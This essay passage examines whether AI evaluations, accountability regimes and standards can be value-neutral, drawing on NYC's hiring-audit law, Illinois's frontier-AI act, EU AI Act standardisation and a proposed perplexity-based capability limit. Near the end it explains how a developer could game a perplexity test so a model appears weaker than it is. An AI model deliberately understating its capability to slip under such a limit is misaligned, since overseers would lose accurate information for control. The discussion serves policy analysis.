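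None of these is a neutral measure of competence. People with different values could accept what each result shows about particular tasks and a particular pass mark, but they may need different tests. GDPx may be the right one for an investor, while a city council that wants help answering residents' letters would learn little from it. An employer deciding whether to rely on a model would get closer to an answer from Epoch's work test than from its index, mainly because the work test is more explicit about what the employer wants.

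### Why people accept a pilot's licence

Defenders of neutrality can point to aviation and surgery. Conservatives and socialists board the same planes, and few of them question who wrote the pilots' exam. If societies can agree on who is fit to fly a plane or perform surgery, they might also be able to agree on whether face-matching software, and the people who run it, are competent.

Establishing competence depends partly on independent checks. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her because they assumed she had been to medical school. A licence can support informed trust only if the examiner is competent and somebody checks that the licence is real.

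But an honest examiner would not have settled the Rekognition dispute, and the more important difference is probably whose interests are at stake. Pilots are on the plane, so they want to land safely as much as their passengers do. A surgeon and her patient both want the patient to recover. Better skill serves everyone involved, so the exam rarely has to favour one person's interests over another's. A police officer, however, doesn't suffer the consequences of a wrongful arrest in the same way as the person arrested.

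Failures are also easier to recognise in aviation than in police use of matching software. Investigators can examine a crash, and regulators can change the training in response. But someone the police question because of a false match may never learn that software was involved, and a missed match usually leaves no trace. Standards that nobody can check against results are more likely to reflect the opinions of whoever wrote them.

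Medicine can keep its exams fairly neutral partly because it requires consent, which leaves so many disputed choices to the patient. A surgeon's licence certifies that she can remove a prostate safely, but a man with a slow-growing cancer can weigh the risks and refuse the operation. People in a database of arrest photographs, by contrast, aren't asked which setting they would prefer.

Even in aviation, the minimum standard for competence can become political. In 2013 American regulators raised the minimum flying time for an airline's first officer from 250 hours to 1,500, with some exceptions. Regional airlines have complained that the rule makes pilots scarce, and pilots' unions have defended it as a safety measure. More data on accidents would help, but someone would still have to decide how much extra safety justifies a small town losing its only flight.

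An exam for Rekognition operators could borrow what works in these professions by testing knowledge and leaving the similarity threshold to public policy. Officers would have to explain what the similarity score means, estimate how many false matches to expect from a database of a given size, and show that they can reject them. People who disagree about policing could accept most of that. An officer who deliberately chose an 80 per cent threshold to look for a missing child could pass, but would fail for using it only because it was the default. However, the IEEE committee wants creators to specify what "safe, ethical, and effective" operation requires, and this exam could not certify that an officer's choices were ethical.

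## Accountability: answerable to whom and for what

Suppose the court's software confuses two defendants with the same name, and a woman who would have attended her hearing spends a weekend in jail. The court may look for the clerk who missed the mistake, while the woman may blame the judge who relied on the score or the company that sold the program. Both can agree that someone should be accountable. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls accountability one of the "golden concepts that no one can be against", and thinks everyone can support it partly because people mean different things by it.

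### The parts of accountability

Bovens defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough, because there may be no particular forum that examines it.

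Evidence can settle some questions about each part of this relationship, but people still have to decide others. The table applies the definition to the woman's case.

| Part | What evidence can check | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whether a document names a person responsible for the software | Whether the clerk, the judge or the supplier ought to answer for a wrong flag |
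| Forum | Whether a review board exists and meets | Whether judges, elected councillors or defendants' groups should sit on it |
| Duty to explain | Whether the court kept records and answered inquiries | What the court owed the woman, and so what it has to justify |
| Judgement | Whether the board questioned the clerk and reached a finding | How much care the board should expect of a clerk |
| Consequences | Whether anyone paid a fine or lost a job | Which penalty fits the mistake |

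*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who makes a similar division. He says accountability involves both establishing facts and "formulating and applying normative standards" for judging conduct.

Some of the decisions in the last column are easy. Hardly anyone would object to firing a clerk who took bribes to change scores. Choosing a forum is harder, because forums have different priorities. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and expects them to reach different judgements about the same conduct. A financial auditor might approve of the court's software because it saves money. Other judges might criticise their colleague for deferring to a score, and a defendants' group might object to jailing anyone on the basis of a prediction.

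Choosing the actor can be just as hard. Many people contribute to a wrong flag, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, blame the person at the top, blame any member, or try to work out what each person did. Bovens thinks the last approach is the most morally adequate because it matches blame to each person's contribution. But it may leave the woman without redress if 20 people each made a small, forgivable mistake, and she might prefer the court to pay her regardless of who was at fault.

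People also want accountability for different reasons. Bovens describes three: to let citizens control officials, to prevent abuses of power, and to help officials learn from mistakes. If an elected council could order the court to change its cut-off, citizens would have more control, but people who fear political interference with judges would be alarmed. The court's records can't show which of these reasons should come first.

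### Where the IEEE committee stops

The IEEE committee's principle covers part of Bovens's scheme. Its "clear lines of responsibility" identify the actors, and its requirement that they be open to inquiry covers the duty to explain. The committee wants designers to record where each component came from, operators to document that they met their requirements, and everyone involved to cooperate with audits in good faith. An investigator could check most of this without taking a position on sentencing.

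The committee is much less definite about who should judge and what the consequences should be. It suggests internal oversight, and possibly external review boards for bodies such as police forces. These boards would have to include groups representing both defendants and victims of crime. That is a sensible way to make a board acceptable to both, but someone still has to decide how many seats each group gets and who breaks a tie. The committee also asks organisations to "consider mechanisms" that would reward ethical results, but doesn't name any.

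It also recommends that suppliers and buyers specify responsibility in their contracts. A contract can assign responsibility clearly and still be unfair to people who never signed it. For example, the supplier might persuade the court to accept all liability for errors, even though only the supplier can correct the code.

The Loomis case shows that accountability depends on what the actor has to explain. According to the committee, the Wisconsin court reasoned that knowing the program's inputs and output, and having access to studies of its accuracy, was enough to protect Loomis's right to due process. His lawyers wanted to test the program itself. Both sides could have agreed on which documents he had received, so more evidence about disclosure would not have settled how much the state had to explain to him.

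### New York's audits of hiring software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, holds employers accountable for automated tools that help them choose whom to hire or promote. Under the law and the rules that implement it, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city.

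The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) imagine a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which just passes the usual 80 per cent test of discrimination in hiring.

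For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the ratio between the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for relying on metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools. The ratio also measures selection rather than error, so it doesn't show how many good applicants the tool rejected.

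Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Asian women. They do not have to test for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy. They may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, though they must still publish the group's size and selection rate. This exception has a statistical reason, since one decision can greatly change the ratio for a tiny group, but it makes the smallest minorities the least likely to get a ratio.

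Missing data also make the impact ratio uncertain. Suppose that, in the example with 200 applicants, another 25 people did not state their sex and none of them advanced. If they were all women, the impact ratio would be 0.64, and if they were all men, it would be 1. The city does not let auditors guess applicants' sex or race, and requires them only to report how many people they left out. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could have impact ratios below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

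### No pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, an employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published this result would comply with the law, but one that skipped the audit would break it even if its ratio were 1. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the city says that Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit.

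This comes close to declared neutrality. The city avoids deciding how much inequality is too much, and job seekers, courts and employers can draw their own conclusions from the same figures. But the figures still result from disputed choices. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the public comments on the rules, which found that employers, auditors and civil society groups disagreed about the law's scope and what counts as an independent audit. It also found that industry lobbying influenced the definition of the tools and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy.

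The definition matters because employers apply it to themselves. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached another way. A tool is therefore covered if the employer gives its score 51 per cent of the weight, but not if the employer weights the score and a manager's opinion equally and never lets the score overrule anyone. The score may affect applicants almost as much in the second case.

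Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out whether employers were following the law. In late 2023 they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

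The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Of the 26 companies that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. In Bovens's terms, the actor can decide that it has nothing to explain, and the forum lacks the information to challenge that decision.

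The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that figure, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the audit could cost far more. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but if they are, declared neutrality fails in practice because job seekers mostly see the audits that employers are happy to show them.

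Job seekers are also a weak forum. The law's designers hoped applicants would use the audits to avoid biased employers. The students, who had been trained for the search, often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. An applicant who did find an audit could decide not to apply, but couldn't question the employer about it.

The city department that enforces the law has more power but used little of it for two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline,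 and three-quarters of them never reached the department. The department agreed to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The Comptroller attributed the gap between one problem and 17 to poor procedure, noting that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. More careful reviewers would probably agree on whether an audit contains the required figures, since that is mostly a factual question, so the gap should not be read as a clash of values.

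### Who chooses what Illinois auditors check

Illinois has gone further with the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this requirement goes beyond similar laws in California and New York. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

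Here, companies write much of the standard they are audited against. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. The legislature chose the subjects but left much of the content to the companies. One company could promise to delay a release if testers find any serious fault, while another promises only that a senior manager will review the fault. Both could keep their promises and receive clean audits, although the first promise protects the public much better.

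A good argument for this arrangement is that legislators know less than developers about how to test new models, and a detailed rule might be out of date before the first audit. But the arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less, since an ambitious framework is easier to violate. Publishing the frameworks may counteract this if customers or lawmakers compare them.

The law firm Skadden says auditors will check developers' compliance, while another firm, Crowell & Moring, says they will examine risks and how developers reduce them. A strict compliance check would establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not necessarily whether those tests were good enough, which was METR's main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so a lot will depend on which standards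 for AI auditors come to accept.

Even choosing what a company must answer for involves a value judgement. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore approve a company's handling of those risks without considering whether its models treat job applicants unfairly. Few people object to preventing catastrophes, but some would put everyday harms first.

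### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, criticised such arrangements in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the quality of its work. An auditor may be unable to judge whether a hospital treats its patients well, but can easily check that it has a complaints procedure and follows it. The hospital then has a reason to put its effort into the procedure. Bovens has a related worry that too much control of officials' integrity can make public bodies less effective and less able to reflect on what they do.

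Local Law 144 fits this criticism well. People disagree about whether software should judge an applicant's "culture fit", but the department only has to check whether the employer posted a recent audit and sent the notices. An employer can comply without ever defending its use of the software. The audits still have some value, because without them nobody outside the company might know that a tool favoured one group, and a rejected applicant could use a published ratio in a discrimination case. Weak enforcement is a separate problem, since even a law with a strict pass mark would achieve little if complaints went to the wrong office.

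Defenders of procedure can reply that Power's criticism overlooks how procedure helps people who disagree about the right result, since they can often agree on a fair way to reach one. Two litigants accept the same judge although each expects to win. Similarly, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who disagree about jailing people who are likely to miss court could both accept that anyone the software flags should be able to see the record, question the court and get an independent decision. Bovens thinks that people may become more willing to accept officials' authority when officials explain themselves and citizens can respond.

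This reply is strong where the procedure gives both sides a real chance to win, but weaker where one side wrote the rules. A job seeker who objects to software that scores "culture fit" has little reason to accept a process in which the employer decides whether the law applies and nobody has to consider the objection. People who lose every time may also come to reject a procedure they once thought fair.

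Procedural accountability is more neutral than effectiveness in one important respect. A tester has to know what software is for to find it effective, but an inspector can establish that the court kept its records and named a responsible official without knowing whether the software leads to reminders or jail. Very few people would oppose either requirement, so these checks come close to uncontested neutrality. However, they don't settle whether the court behaved acceptably. To decide that, a forum has to judge the purpose, the metric and the cut-off, and someone has already decided who sits on the forum. The woman who spent the weekend in jail might learn from the inspector's report that she can complain to a review board, but not whether its members will think that fewer missed hearings justified jailing her.

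## Who writes the standards

Most courts and employers will look for a standard rather than work out their own metric, cut-off and test of competence for every program they buy. The people who write the standard make those choices for everyone who adopts it. In the European Union, some standards for AI will have legal force, and a dispute over who writes them led to a formal complaint against the European Commission, the EU's executive.

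### From legal duty to technical standard

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for any particular use. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The EU has used this method for product safety since 1985, and the European Commission described how it works for AI in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

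1. Legislators write general duties into a law.
2. The Commission asks European standards bodies to work out how companies can meet the duties. For AI, it sent a request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended version in 2025. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
3. Experts draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21.
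4. CEN and CENELEC invite public comments on each draft, and their national members normally vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A product that meets a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it complies with the legal duties the standard covers.

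Standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. Companies can ignore them and prove compliance some other way, but most will probably follow them, because companies that do are presumed to comply. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

The 2023 request, quoted in *Standardised bias*, was for standards that minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Bias baked in*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites two academics who say that companies have never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Setting a limit on that also takes a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much risk of burns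 is tolerable, but parents and toymakers both want children to be safe. Employers and job applicants have less of a shared interest when a standard sets how often hiring software may be unfair.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

Article 9 of the AI Act contains the duty that most openly requires a value judgement. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no scale for judging acceptability. For many high-risk systems, the provider also checks its own compliance, so the company that wants to sell the product judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

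Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified applicants, and its supplier can reduce this to 5 per cent but no further. If 2,000 qualified people apply, the improved tool will still wrongly reject 100 of them. A standard could handle those 100 people in several ways.

| What the standard could require | Who decides how many wrongful rejections are acceptable |
|---|---|
| The tool wrongly rejects no more than 5 per cent of qualified applicants | The committee that writes the standard |
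| The supplier sets its own limit, records its reasons and stays within it | The supplier |
| The tool does no worse than human recruiters | The committee, by treating the recruiters' error rate as good enough |
| The supplier agrees a limit with applicants' representatives | The supplier and the representatives |

Standards bodies tend to prefer requirements like the second. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said they focus more on process than on outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. He added that a system could carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, and still be biased (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Michael Power had the same worry about auditors.

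In its checklist for reviewing standards, the Commission asks for firmer requirements, with wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. Two inspectors with opposite politics should then reach the same verdict on a hiring tool. But they can judge whether 5 per cent is acceptable only if the committee has already set that limit. If the supplier set it, the inspectors can agree only on whether the supplier kept to it.

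Values can also enter through definitions. Some members of JTC 21 wanted to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. But that standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company might accept a biased hiring tool because it saves more money than any lawsuit would cost. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

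### Is an acceptable risk enough for trust?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU's approach conflates being trustworthy with posing an acceptable risk. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act kept the acceptability test.

Laux and colleagues object partly to who decides which risks are acceptable. Under the Act, technical experts make that decision, most of them working for developers, and the people who will live with those risks may see them differently. An engineer knows far better than an applicant how often a hiring tool makes mistakes, but Laux and colleagues draw on political theory to argue that this knowledge should not give the engineer more political say.

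They also object to labelling a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale. They think trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time, through repeated controls, communication and accountability. They also think it depends on the institution using the system as well as on the technology. People from groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust a label that others accept. The article focuses on public services, where people often can't refuse to deal with the system.

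*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more sympathetic reading: the CE mark is a shortcut that lets people rely on a system they can't examine, while regulators oversee the certification. The IEEE committee made a similar point when it compared informed trust to boarding a plane. A regulator also needs a yes-or-no rule, because a product is either on the market or not, and the Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale. These points answer much of the complaint about timing, but not the complaint about who decides. From better monitoring, the engineer and the applicant could learn how many people the tool rejects, but they would still have no way to determine how many is too many.

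### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published its own count, based mainly on LinkedIn profiles and posts. It identified 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The count is incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that more than 200 experts had registered. If there were exactly 200, and everyone the Observatory found was a member, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39 to 68 per cent. The Observatory saw no reason to expect some kinds of member to advertise their role more than others, but consultants looking for clients might well do so.

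In the same response, the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it reported that, in a questionnaire launched by the committee's own inclusiveness group in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be right if the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. Moving the Observatory's 24 consultants out of the corporate group would make its count 62 per cent non-corporate. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays, and consultants don't have to disclose their clients publicly. Even the Commission can't tell from the membership list, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert.

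The headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National delegations vote on the standards, while the trade union and consumer organisations that the EU funds to take part have no vote. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told the Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries supported very similar views and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed.

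Other interests have some important roles. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. But the confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, far less than a large technology company can spend.

None of these figures shows that companies have weakened a particular standard. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence because it shows what some members wanted and why it mattered. Outsiders can rarely find this out, because the committee's minutes and working documents are confidential.

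### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on policy.

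European Ombudsman Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones when deciding how to protect safety and fundamental rights.

CEN and CENELEC defended their process in an annex to the Commission's reply of February 2026. Their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, but anyone interested can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They said that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

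In its reply, the Commission stressed its own supervision. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, without voting or drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope, their structure and how they fitted together. The Commission will review each standard again before citing it, and national governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

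The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, this requirement would exclude anyone who works for a company that sells AI. But the Observatory had also asked for disclosure, and people who disclose an interest can still take part. The Commission said someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

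It also argued that the court ruling on public access covers only standards it has cited, because drafts and minutes are not yet law. Releasing them, it said, would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. However, the committee makes its choices while drafting, so someone who reads only the final standard can see a limit of 5 per cent but not that a member proposed 2 per cent or why the others refused.

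In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* praised the Commission's cooperation but said important questions about transparency remained. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the standards' substance, and was working to involve civil society more. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and her office announced this two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

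The decision finds no fault with the Commission's supervision of the process, but it doesn't address whether the resulting standards will be neutral. Anjinho's suggestions move the process towards declared neutrality.

### The case for expert drafting

The best argument for leaving the writing of standards to experts is that a reproducible test of an AI system is hard to write. Whoever writes one must know how such systems fail, which measurements are practical, and how a supplier might cheat. Most legislators don't know these things. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who opposes leaving decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations, grants that the law would be even more complex if it had to contain all the technical details.

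Experts with opposed interests can also agree on a good deal. They might all accept the same way to sample job applicants, the same way to report missing data, or the same number of test cases to support a given error rate. Lawyers for opposing sides in litigation accepted recall and precision for similar reasons. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a public authority can catch at least some choices that conflict with the law.

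This argument is convincing about measurement but weaker about limits. A statistician can tell legislators that lowering a hiring tool's wrongful rejections from 5 to 3 per cent would mean accepting more unqualified candidates, but has no special authority to say whether the trade-off is worth it. Experts could write the test and leave the limit to elected officials. The Act allows something like this, because the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if it found a finished standard unsatisfactory.

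### Standards that arrived late

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional and temporary measure in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft went well, they would publish it without a final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This would help companies that need guidance, but a trade union with a good objection might have to wait while companies used the version it objected to.

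The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to reach this stage. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. It did go to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July. iTeh Standards still listed it as "not harmonized", and the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

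Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 in 2026 and 35 in development. The risk management standard, the natural place to explain how to judge whether a risk is acceptable, is still in development. The published documents include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. The duties would then apply by December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover.

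### NIST leaves the limit to the user

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its best-known general guidance is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the agency that tested document-search software. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risk, identify the risks in a particular use, measure them, and decide what to do about them.

NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is the amount of risk an organisation will accept to achieve its aims. One employer could reject a hiring tool that wrongly turns away 5 per cent of qualified applicants, another could buy it, and both could follow the framework. However, NIST says that organisations should stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening.

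People with different values can therefore share NIST's procedure more easily than a European standard with a fixed limit. But the result isn't neutral for the applicants, because the employer decides how much risk is acceptable and the applicants bear most of it. Laux and colleagues criticise the same arrangement in the EU.

Even the shared procedure has become a political issue. NIST's framework asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House, recommended that NIST remove such references, along with those to misinformation and climate change. Supporters could say that this removes a political position from a technical document, while critics could answer that leaving misinformation off a list of risks is also a political position.

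### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In the same month, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which makes neutrality a criterion. Federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

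The exception for judgements that users can see is close to declared neutrality, despite the name of the principle. The guidance for agencies also relies heavily on disclosure. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to obtain at least the supplier's rules on acceptable use, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that want more can ask how the supplier trained the model and tested it for bias, and what standing instructions it gives the model. The guidance sets no minimum score for models. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

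A supplier's test might look like the one in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request in a pair might be to defend a Democratic policy on health care and the other to defend the Republican alternative. Another AI model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused to answer.

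Such a test can reveal when a model writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a joke for the other. But someone has to choose the pairs and decide which are symmetrical. If one side of a dispute relies on a false claim about vaccines, treating both sides equally may conflict with answering truthfully.

Defenders of the order have a good example in image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Someone who asks for a picture of America's founders has reason to complain about such changes, whatever their politics. The order also covers only what the government buys. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order doesn't dictate what models must say and only stops developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements.

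The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the order would push companies to adjust their models to the government's ideology to win contracts, and to abandon work that makes models less biased and more accurate. The order's wording partly supports this argument. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "dogma" and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the ideas it objects to, but names no ideas from the political right. If a federal health official asked a model why the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied gave Black patients less help, a truthful answer would mention unequal access to care, which some people would call systemic racism.

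Before the order, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can only approximate political neutrality, for instance by presenting several reasonable views or disclosing a model's bias. If they are right, an agency that buys a "neutral" model has accepted one approximation over others. Its officials may have good reasons for that choice, but they can't rely on the supplier's documents to settle it.

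### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

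Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely words each time. A model that gave all four words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

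Scoring a model on how well it predicts text looks more neutral than most measures of ability. It needs no panel of graders, no list of valuable jobs and no weighting of recall against precision. Anyone with the model's probabilities and the same text will get the same number. But someone still has to choose the text, and that choice affects the score because a model could predict novels badly and computer code very well.

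On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the idea. But Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A model can become much better at writing software this way without predicting text any better, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more powerful.

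A company could game a perplexity test to make its model look weaker. It could adjust the model to halve the probability it gives to each correct word and spread the difference over other words. If the correct word still ranked first, the model could write the same text as before, but its perplexity would double. The reverse happened with Vickers and colleagues' cancer model, which kept the same AUC while its advice became dangerous.

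Perplexity is also an odd way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time, though those models were far less capable than people at most work. A company could still use perplexity to compare its new models with its old ones, but it would need other tests to measure how far either exceeds people.

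Kaplan's objections are mostly about whether perplexity is a good proxy, and evidence could settle much of that. Researchers could compare the perplexity of many models with their success at real tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. But this wouldn't show where to set the limit or how strong the safeguards must be. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits, which would give the companies a role in setting their own rules. Corporate Europe Observatory objects to companies having much the same role on JTC 21.

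## Ways of handling the values that remain

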